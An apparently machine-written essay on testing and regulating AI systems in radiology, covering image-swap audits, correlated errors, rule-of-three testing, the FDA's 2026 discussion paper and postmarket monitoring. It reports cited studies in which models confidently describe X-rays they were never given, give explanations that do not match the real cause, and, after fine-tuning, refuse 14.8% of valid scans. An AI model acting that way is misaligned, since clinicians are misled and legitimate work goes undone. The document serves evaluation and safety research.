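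DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Their networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at both the old and new hospitals. If either feature correlates with the disease in both places, a model that relies on it will look accurate in both.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models that reviewers found a year into the pandemic, and notes that more data does not necessarily help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one known shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public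 dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV, from Spain. Yet DeGrave and colleagues' networks also did badly on images from elsewhere after training on BIMCV combined with another Spanish collection. Models can still learn other shortcuts from a dataset that passes checks for known ones, especially once developers combine it with a second source.

Researchers could trace these failures because they had the training images, knew where each one came from and could retrain the networks. Each network also took only an image and returned a number, so any change in the number came from a change in the image. A hospital rarely has the training data for a commercial product of any kind, but it can still change the image and see whether the answer changes.

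### Swapping the X-ray

In their June 2026 audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia and colleagues put 2,548 yes/no questions to eight systems with downloadable weights. Most of the questions (1,852) asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and the others asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray correctly. Five systems were vision-language models, and two were language models that received the question without the image. The eighth was a simple classifier that answered only the finding questions. It combined RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on unlabelled chest X-rays, with a separate logistic regression for each finding.

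The main test works like this. Take 100 questions that a model has answered correctly, and replace each X-ray with another patient's that has the same label, so that both patients have pneumonia or neither does. The right answer is the same as before. Suppose the model changes 20 of its answers anyway. Now replace each original X-ray with one that has the opposite label. All 100 answers should change, but suppose only 50 do. The swap score is the difference:

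swap score = share changed after the opposite-label swap − share changed after the same-label swap

Here the score is 50 − 20 = 30 points. A perfect reader would score 100. A model that always answers yes scores 0, and a model that changes its answers at random averages 0, no matter how often it changes them.

| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap score | Balanced accuracy |
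|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on RAD-DINO features | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 63.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 61.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 27B, question only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, question only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 43.3% |

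(Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. It covers the 1,976 questions that need the image, or for the simple classifier the 1,400 of them that it could answer. Gemma's swap score differs slightly from the subtraction because it left some questions unanswered.)

LLaVA-Med, a model with medical training, answered yes to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when a swap left the label the same as when it reversed the label. The other three vision-language models and the simple classifier used the image, but after a swap that reversed the label, they kept between 40% and 52% of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong.

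Ordinary accuracy would not have shown this. MedGemma 27B answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly without seeing any X-rays, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It reached 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, because it answered yes to nearly everything.

The swap results probably make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, so some replacement X-rays were mislabeled. A system that kept its answer on one of those may have read the image correctly. The systems also saw images only 224 pixels on a side. But on a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists who saw larger versions scored 86% and 82% against the same labels, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

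The simple classifier did better than every vision-language model on the finding questions, by at least three points of balanced accuracy on the questions they shared. Its swap score may be inflated, since its training data included most of the replacement X-rays. Evidence from the original images is mixed on whether it did better on X-rays it had trained on. Where every finding was present, it was right slightly more often on those X-rays than on others (96.4% against 93.5%). On the larger set, which also included X-rays without the finding, its balanced accuracy was lower on the X-rays it had trained on (61.9% against 66.9%). Its lead over the vision-language models is stronger evidence for using a fixed list of outputs than for narrow training, because the classifier was a small final stage on top of an encoder that developers could use for many other tasks.

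An audit like this can also make errors more predictable. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed no more than 6%. A hospital with those figures would know not to rely on those three systems for atelectasis, whatever their average accuracy.

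The systems' confidence could not replace the audit, because their average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98%. Several models in the second version of RadLE were also overconfident. Among correct answers, average confidence was lower for those that depended on the part of the X-ray a radiologist had marked than for those that did not.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed models because they wanted token probabilities and fixed settings. This is a serious gap, since closed models have the best RadLE scores. The swaps require only a model's answers, so anyone with access to a closed model could run them.

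The closest evidence on closed models comes from tests that omit the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models about images they had not supplied. On average, the models described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Four closed models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks with the images removed. A model that describes a missing X-ray might still read a real one correctly, so these results do not replace the swap test. They do show that a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a closed model uses the scan.

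### Repeats, wording and updates

Unlike locked classifiers, language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers to the same input can vary. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token, but some variation remains on hosted services. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites work that traces part of this remaining variation to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in the result can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

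In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a search for private details in clinical notes gave varying results across five trials with identical inputs and a temperature of zero. The researchers attributed the variation entirely to the provider's infrastructure. The software a hospital uses to run the model may also matter. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in exploratory runs, identical model files gave different outputs through two functions of the same software library.

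Variation between runs depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) ran the first version of that test three times on each of five chat models. They measured agreement between runs with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 averaged 0.64, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.53 and Grok-4 0.41. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged about zero, but it got almost every case wrong, and kappa is not very informative when nearly all the scores are the same. The researchers compared scores rather than diagnoses, so two different wrong diagnoses counted as agreement, and the real variation was probably larger.

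Newer models can still reach different conclusions when run again on the same data. In the finance study *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents judged whether a sample of data showed that returns were predictable. Each of three current models reached the same conclusion in all three runs on 70–85% of the samples, while the open model Qwen3-32B did so on 15–45%.

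Average scores vary less between runs than individual answers do. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) found that when language models labelled changes over time in radiology reports, their scores had a standard deviation of less than one point over five runs. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), one score for how well GPT-5.4 backed its clinical claims with quotations ranged from 75.6% to 81.3% over three identical rounds. However, a steady average does not make individual errors predictable. A model could be wrong about 10% of patients in every run, but a different 10% each time, and the hospital would know the error rate well without knowing which patients were affected.

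A hospital can avoid most of this variation between identical runs. In the questions Lotfinia and colleagues assembled, 88 pairs of X-ray and finding appeared more than once with identical input. They ran the models on their own institution's hardware at temperature zero and asked for one-word answers. Every vision-language model gave matching answers on all 88 pairs, except Gemma, which matched on 87. Less is known about agents that act on their answers. According to *Same Patient, Different Order*, no earlier study had compared the medical orders an agent places for the same patient in identical runs.

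Wording is harder to control, because a small edit can change the result completely. When Lotfinia and colleagues dropped the instruction to answer in one word, LLaVA-Med gave a usable answer to 1.5% of the questions and Mistral to 0.2%, while Qwen still answered them all. Some of the failures were long explanations that hit a length limit. LLaVA-Med's few answers also switched from yes to no, but only because the software that processed its output counted the "No." in sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number" as an answer. A milder change, phrasing the question in a radiologist's style, made much less difference.

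Some instructions push errors in one direction. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, measured how often models answered a question as if they could see the evidence when the image was blank or wrong. For one open model, asking for a direct answer raised the rate from 45% to 90%. Asadi and colleagues found much the same in closed models, most of which described missing images 90–100% of the time when given instructions common in benchmark tests. An instruction that makes answers easier to score can therefore stop a model from mentioning that something is wrong.

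A company can also replace the model behind a web service without telling its users, or give different users different versions. Datta and colleagues recorded the model name and date of each test, but they could not fix the settings or rule out unannounced changes. Newer versions are not always safer. Asadi and colleagues found that some of the newest models invented images more often than their predecessors.

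An update can cause errors even if the model gets no worse at ranking cases. If the update halved every score, a hospital that kept its old threshold would miss cases it used to flag. Rules for handling model changes help only if the hospital knows the model has changed. Banks also replace their fraud models often, but a bank that retrains its own model knows when it changed and can compare the results before and after.

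### Explanations that don't match the cause

A general model's written reasoning sometimes reveals which answers to distrust. Datta and colleagues gave GPT-5 an abnormal chest X-ray. It correctly described a narrow heart and a low diaphragm, both signs of overinflated lungs, but then concluded that the X-ray was normal. A radiologist who read the whole answer would notice the contradiction.

A false explanation is more dangerous when it is consistent. In another case the right diagnosis was a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed the swelling, reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. The diagnosis follows from the reported cysts, so only someone who looks at the scan can tell that they do not exist.

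Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. They also trained a small language model, with no access to images, on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. By learning patterns in the questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from that benchmark. Its explanations described X-rays it had not seen, and some were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

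RadAgent's record of its steps had a related weakness: it usually left out the hints that had changed its answers. Heatmaps for narrow classifiers can mislead too, so DeGrave and colleagues tested theirs by swapping the markers. Researchers can test a written explanation in a similar way, by editing the finding out of the image and asking again, but a radiologist with a full worklist has no time to do this.

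### One model, many hospitals

Suppose patients whose first scan shows nothing go to a second hospital, and each hospital uses a detector that misses 10% of cases. If the two detectors fail independently, both miss the disease in 1% of cases. If both hospitals use the same model and the scans are alike, both miss it in close to 10%, because the mistakes fall on the same people. A second opinion is then worth very little, even though each hospital's error rate is unchanged.

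When institutions share a model, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalizing, in 2021, the worry that a shared model's errors become perfectly correlated across institutions. Using separate models usually offers some protection. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person. The protection is only partial because some cases, such as a very faint bleed on a scan, are hard for every model.

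Buying general models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than a hospital would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base design chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As general models improve, the proportion of their errors that they share may therefore rise, even if they make fewer errors overall.

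Correlation also reduces the value of asking several copies of a model. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model. Ten copies are then worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 forecasters. Using a second model as a checker has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them.

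All these figures come from exam questions and forecasts, so they don't measure how strongly two medical detectors would share errors after separate fine-tuning on one base model. Narrow classifiers can also share errors across sites, since hundreds of hospitals ran the same Epic sepsis formula. A shared base model adds correlation between products that look separate, such as a bleed detector and a fracture detector in one hospital, or tools from two competing suppliers.

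The risk is probably greatest in fraud detection, because criminals deliberately look for errors. A thief who finds a pattern of payments that one bank's model misses could use it at every bank with the same model. One advantage of shared errors is that many institutions can report the same fault and the developer can fix it once. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and a missed disease or fraud often goes undetected for weeks or months.

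### A cat in place of an X-ray

A good argument for general models is that they can flag a faulty input, whereas a narrow classifier scores any image it receives, even a blank one or a scan of the wrong body part.

Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. The simple classifier still reported the finding for 84% of the questions. Gemma declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions, nearly always because the picture didn't show a chest. When random noise replaced the X-rays, the classifier reported the finding for 77% of the questions, and Gemma declined to answer 840.

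The other two vision-language models that used the image were less helpful, because they said no whenever they answered a question about the cat or the noise. That answer is literally true of a cat, but a hospital would record it as a negative result for a patient whose X-ray never arrived. It also doesn't show whether the model detected the wrong picture or just found no sign of disease.

Closed models have made the opposite mistake, answering questions about images that were missing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from several kinds of image without supplying any, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. Taken together, diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, were much more common than normal results or refusals. Ahmed and colleagues later gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about chest X-rays with the images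 removed. On average, the models answered 48% of the questions as if nothing were missing, declined 36% and returned nothing for the rest.

Training can improve this. Ahmed and colleagues began with ten open models that answered 45–88% of questions about blank or wrong images as if the evidence were there. They fine-tuned each model on questions paired with the right image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and taught it to decline all but the first. The rate fell to 3–18%. (Both ranges are probably a little high, because the automatic judge was stricter than human raters.) For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, the average results were:

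| Image | Answered as if valid, before | Answered as if valid, after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The trained model also refused 14.8% of valid images, up from 2.6%. Wrong images are rare in a hospital, so the valid scans refused would far outnumber the wrong images caught. If 10 scans in 10,000 were wrong images of the right kind, the model would, at these rates, catch seven or eight of them and refuse about 1,480 valid scans.

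A narrow classifier can also have a separate check on its inputs. IDx-DR, for example, returns a notice when its photographs are too poor to use. Ahmed and colleagues tried a check based on SigLIP, a contrastive model that compares the image with the question. When used with a Qwen model that hadn't received their training, the check let through about as few wrong images as their training did, but it rejected about a quarter of the valid ones. A product that takes only chest X-rays would need a simpler check, because the check would have to recognize just one kind of image.

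Neither approach would catch the most worrying mix-up, in which a chest X-ray ends up in another patient's file. Ahmed and colleagues' questions were often about details of a particular image, so the model could have detected a mismatch. Asking whether an X-ray shows pneumonia wouldn't reveal the mix-up, because the question applies to any patient's chest X-ray. To catch that error, software would have to compare the X-ray with the patient's earlier ones or check the identity recorded with the image.

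## How to test a system whose inputs and outputs are open

Software that compares each X-ray with the patient's earlier ones can catch a patient mix-up, but only because someone anticipated that mistake. A system that accepts any question and writes any answer can fail in ways nobody has listed. Defenders of narrow classifiers doubt that anyone can test such a system properly before patients depend on it.

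Testing is possible in principle, but it requires a realistic sample of how people will use the system, which nobody has before it is sold. The FDA is considering whether to move some of the testing to after sale. So far there is little evidence that testing after sale would catch dangerous faults quickly enough.

### The rule of three

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero, because the tests may have missed its failures by luck. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

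(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes all n tests, its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Aidoc used 280 scans for each finding, so a perfect result would put the failure rate below about 1.1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.7%. Only about half of the scans had the finding, so a perfect result would limit the share of cases missed to about 2.1%.

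A system with open inputs can still be tested, because the margin of error depends on the number of test cases, not the number of possible inputs. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But the test cases have to be a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, and before sale the developer has to guess what those will be. Users may also start asking different questions once they learn what the system can do.

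Even a fair sample puts an upper bound only on the average failure rate. If a report-drafting system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, that bound is 0.1%. The system could still fail on every patient with one rare disease, as long as that disease makes up no more than about 0.1% of cases.

Each type of use therefore needs its own tests. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 tests per use without a failure. A product with 11 uses would need 3,300 tests, and one with 1,000 uses would need 300,000. Conversations are even harder to test, because if each patient message could take ten medically different forms, five messages would allow 100,000 different conversations. Many would be similar enough to test together, but someone has to decide which ones, and a bad grouping could hide a fault.

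Software can run 300,000 tests fairly quickly, so the bottleneck is marking the answers. A second language model could do the marking, but it would have to be very accurate. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and the marker judges 95% of both right and wrong answers correctly, it would reject 95 of the wrong answers and 495 of the right ones. The failure rate would then look like 5.9% instead of 1%. Doctors could correct most of this error by reviewing the 590 rejected answers, which is far less work than reading all 10,000. They would still miss the five wrong answers that the marker accepted, and those might all be of one kind if the marker fails to recognize a type of mistake that the tested system makes.

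### The FDA's discussion paper

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, discusses these problems and is the source of the warning about "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" quoted earlier. The agency says on its page for the paper that the document is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do everything it describes.

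Formal policy could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance years later.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the most detailed account of the FDA's paper, the agency would first place each function of a device on a grid with two scales. One scale is autonomy, which rises from giving information to directing someone to act, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Functions with more autonomy and more serious consequences would need more evidence.

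On this grid, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Among functions the software performs on its own, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a device's place on the grid. The FDA would also consider how a conversation could realistically develop, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure, because it increases sensitivity at the expense of specificity.

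A drafted radiology report is harder to place on the grid. The draft is information for a specialist who will check it, but a patient could die if the draft omits a bleed and the specialist misses it too. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber is a business lobby whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models. It warns that sharp lines on the grid would encourage companies to design products around those lines instead of the risk. That seems likely, because companies already word their claims narrowly to match a predicate device.

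The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such functions may need tighter controls because people without medical training are less able to recognize errors. The FDA's argument is stronger when a patient will act directly on the answer, but the Chamber's is stronger for a tool that only prepares questions for the patient's next appointment.

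### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA suggests evaluating devices before sale with a "competency assessment" loosely based on how physicians train and qualify. It would begin with benchmarking, or large numbers of tests outside patient care. The company would have to test the finished product as people will use it, because results for the foundation model alone would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the FDA would choose among them according to the device's use and risk.

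| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use under pressure from the user, and expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistency over repeated runs and reworded questions, and performance in different groups of patients |
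| Agents | Planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and getting human approval before irreversible steps |

These tests would check for several faults that researchers have found in general models, such as false confidence and answers that change with the wording of the question. But the FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether independent organizations could maintain the test data and run part of the assessment. If these organizations kept the cases private and gave every company the same test, hospitals could compare products more easily.

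Because benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real care, a second stage called clinical confirmation would follow. The FDA describes five approaches, in rising order of rigour:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which uses stored data from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs on live cases but its outputs play no part in care.
3. Standardized patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients.
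4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study.

Shadow deployment is the best answer to the sampling problem, because the hospital supplies a realistic mix of cases. A hospital that takes 2,000 X-rays a week would provide about 100,000 test cases a year without exposing patients to the device's mistakes. But if radiologists never see the drafts, the test can't show whether they would catch the errors. Shadow deployment also works badly for a chatbot, because a patient's next message depends on the chatbot's last answer. Actors can hold a real conversation with it, but 60 conversations without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 5%.

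An open question may have no single right answer. The FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The median clinician is the easier standard, and a device could match it on average while missing things that clinicians almost never miss, so the comparison would need to report the device's worst errors as well as its average performance.

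### How far the physician analogy holds

Nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet. Medical students answer a sample of questions and see a sample of patients, then work under supervision for years. If society accepts this for people who can face any medical problem, it seems unreasonable to require exhaustive tests of software. Software is also easier to examine, because a developer can test a model on 100,000 cases and the results apply to every hospital that runs the same version with the same settings.

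Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. An exam can sample a small part of medicine because human abilities tend to be correlated. A person who can explain how to treat a rare tumour can almost certainly tell whether there is an X-ray on the screen. General models don't follow this pattern. GPT-5 did very well on licensing questions and badly on brain tumour scans, and several models have described X-rays that nobody gave them. Examiners also have much less experience of how models go wrong than of how doctors do, and what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.

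Doctors are also accountable for their mistakes and can lose their licences. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted this responsibility for its device, but that is easier to do for a yes/no result with a known error rate than for any sentence a model might write.

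Finally, a company can replace a model over a weekend, whereas a doctor's knowledge and habits change little in the days after an exam. Any new blind spot in the replacement then reaches every hospital that uses it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the idea of general "competency" and wants companies to test systems on defined tasks under the conditions of intended use. Its members would benefit from narrower tests, but the rule of three supports the objection, because a low failure rate on one task is not evidence of a low rate on another. The most useful part of the analogy with doctors is probably their years of supervised practice, which show how they handle the cases that actually arrive.

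### When the model changes

Change control plans let a maker release expected updates without a new submission. Under FDA guidance, a plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Covington notes that the first of these plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. The FDA could make policy for generative devices the same way, through individual clearances.

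These plans work better for a product with a short list of outputs, such as a2z's triage software, than for a drafting system, which would need a minimum result for every finding.

A plan also assumes that the maker decides when the model changes, but many generative devices will depend on a model that another company runs. If that company updates its model, the medical device changes too, and the error rates measured in testing may no longer apply. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the device maker's own. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls would help makers detect and respond to these updates.

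The simplest protection is a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice of changes, which Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate now. In 2024 Innolitics also proposed to the FDA that makers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes to cloud models. This would probably reveal a large change within a day, but it would be much less likely to reveal a narrow one. If an update broke the device on a type of case that makes up 0.1% of use, a random set of 300 test cases would have only a 26% chance of including one. A maker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids unannounced updates, but it can't use the best closed models.

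The FDA has also suggested voluntary master files, in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency confidential information about the model. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a system for drugs, where the manufacturer of a gel capsule may want to keep its ingredients secret, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

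A master file could describe a model's design, the source of its training data, its known failures in health care and its developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but they would still have to show that their own products work. The commitments on updates would probably be the most useful part, because a device maker can't tell from how a model was trained how often the finished device will miss a bleed. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. A company that sells mainly to the general public may see little reason to take on obligations for a few device makers, although Innolitics thinks disclosure could become a selling point.

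European rules combine similar checks. In the EU, independent organizations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before sale and must approve significant changes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a provision, much like a change control plan, that covers changes to a learning system if the maker specified them at the first assessment. The EU and the UK require makers to monitor their devices after sale. In 2024 the British regulator, the MHRA, started AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to test AI devices and find gaps in the rules, though the devices still need approval.

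### Monitoring after sale

If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before a system is sold, makers would have to do more monitoring afterwards. They could repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and look for drift, meaning gradual changes in the inputs or in performance. The agency has asked whether AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

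Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a premarket study covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that paying for a premarket study can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics works for device makers, so the second argument partly reflects its customers' financial interests. The first argument is sound, because Epic's sepsis model did badly in Michigan even though the company had tested it.

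But that failure came to light only three years after the model's release, and such a delay can harm many patients. Suppose hospitals use a system to draft 20,000 reports a week, and 1% of the drafts contain a serious error. An update raises the rate to 2%. If clinicians review 100 random drafts a week, they need about eight weeks, or 800 drafts, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise (with a 5% risk of a false alarm). By then the system has made about 1,600 extra serious errors, and patients have depended on radiologists to catch them. Reviewing 800 drafts a week would reduce that to about 200 extra errors, but someone would have to pay for the additional reviews.

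The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every error. A bank learns of many missed frauds when customers complain, yet US guidance on bank models still generally calls for validation before use as well as monitoring. A missed tumour may be found years later at another hospital, and some are never found. Sampling drafts would be a useful measure of how often reviewers disagree with the system, but it may miss the cases that both got wrong.

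The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In a letter dated 19 October, the last day for comments, the American College of Radiology urged the agency to use clinical monitoring and risk controls that depend on the context (Targeted News Service published the headline and date). The college had earlier recommended building oversight of generative devices on existing quality programmes, including its own registries. That would save time and let hospitals pool their results, so a fault too rare for one hospital to notice might be clear across 200.

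On the same day, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an industry group, sent a letter calling for a "practical" monitoring framework, according to Targeted News Service. In an earlier letter, CTA told the FDA that there were few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools in use, or how. The shortage of protocols is a serious problem for anyone who wants monitoring to replace other tests soon.

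Companies and medical groups also disagree about who should do the work. The FDA received more than 100 comments in an earlier consultation on the real-world performance of AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, while device companies opposed new requirements. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) had already reported in January 2025 that the device lobby AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the radiologists wanted updated pathways.

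Less testing before sale is reasonable only if makers accept firm duties afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts monitoring in proportion to risk, so an agreement is possible. But if the FDA relaxed premarket tests and left monitoring largely voluntary, patients would lose the protection of those tests without gaining the protection of required monitoring.

### Staged supervision in Utah

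A pilot in Utah is one example of supervised practice for an AI system. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

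Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. The last column gives the highest failure rate, calculated by the rule of three, that is consistent with seeing no errors by the end of each stage.

| Patients | Physician's role | Limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

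This is a sensible design for a low-risk use. Testing on real patients largely avoids the sampling problem, and a physician protects the first 100 against mistakes. On the FDA's grid, the AI would have high autonomy but mostly limited consequences. The fixed list of treatments also makes the AI far easier to check than a system that could prescribe anything.

Any uncommon group will still include few patients. Some acne drugs are unsuitable in pregnancy. If 2% of patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten, and even if the system decided all ten correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be 26%. A physician should therefore keep approving prescriptions for such groups after other patients have moved to the next stage. The level of supervision should also depend more on the number of errors than on the number of patients, so five serious errors in the first 100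 patients would not justify reducing it.

A hospital could use similar stages for drafted radiology reports. In the first stage, radiologists would read each scan without seeing the draft. In the second, they would check the draft before signing the report. In the third, colleagues would review a random sample. The hospital could move common findings to the later stages first and keep rare ones in the first stage, perhaps for years. This would save less time, but patients' care would not depend on treating results for one finding as evidence about another.

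### Evidence that monitoring could replace premarket tests

Researchers could begin by giving a monitoring team stored records from past failures, such as the original Epic sepsis model and some recalled devices, mixed with records from devices that worked well, without revealing which were which. The team would receive the records week by week and decide when to raise an alarm. This would show how long the team took to detect each fault and how many false alarms it raised about good devices. The test would be fairly cheap, though hospitals would need records of what eventually happened to the patients.

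In a harder test, researchers would plant faults in a system during shadow deployment, when its outputs can't affect care, without telling the monitors when or whether they had done so. They might replace the base model with a weaker one, make the system ignore one disease, or introduce an error that affects only children. The rule of three applies here too. If the monitors caught all of 59 randomly chosen faults within the agreed time, researchers could be 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 5% of faults like those. But researchers can plant only the faults they think of.

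A randomized comparison would give the most direct evidence. Some hospitals would get a low-risk device after benchmarks and shadow deployment, with intensive monitoring, and others would get it only after a full prospective study. Researchers would count harm to patients in both groups from the first day, including the second group's wait, because delaying a useful device can also hurt patients.

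For each planted or real fault, the researchers should estimate

extra errors = uses per week × rise in error rate × weeks until hospitals stop using the faulty version

and compare the likely harm from those errors with the harm that a premarket study would have prevented. For advice about poison ivy, monitoring could well turn out to be the better choice. For software that orders stroke drugs on its own, one error can kill, so a system that learns from errors after they happen is a poor substitute for testing beforehand.

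The last term in the formula includes the time it takes to act. A maker that wants a lighter premarket review should have to show that it can withdraw a faulty version from every hospital within days, and that an outside party can order the withdrawal.
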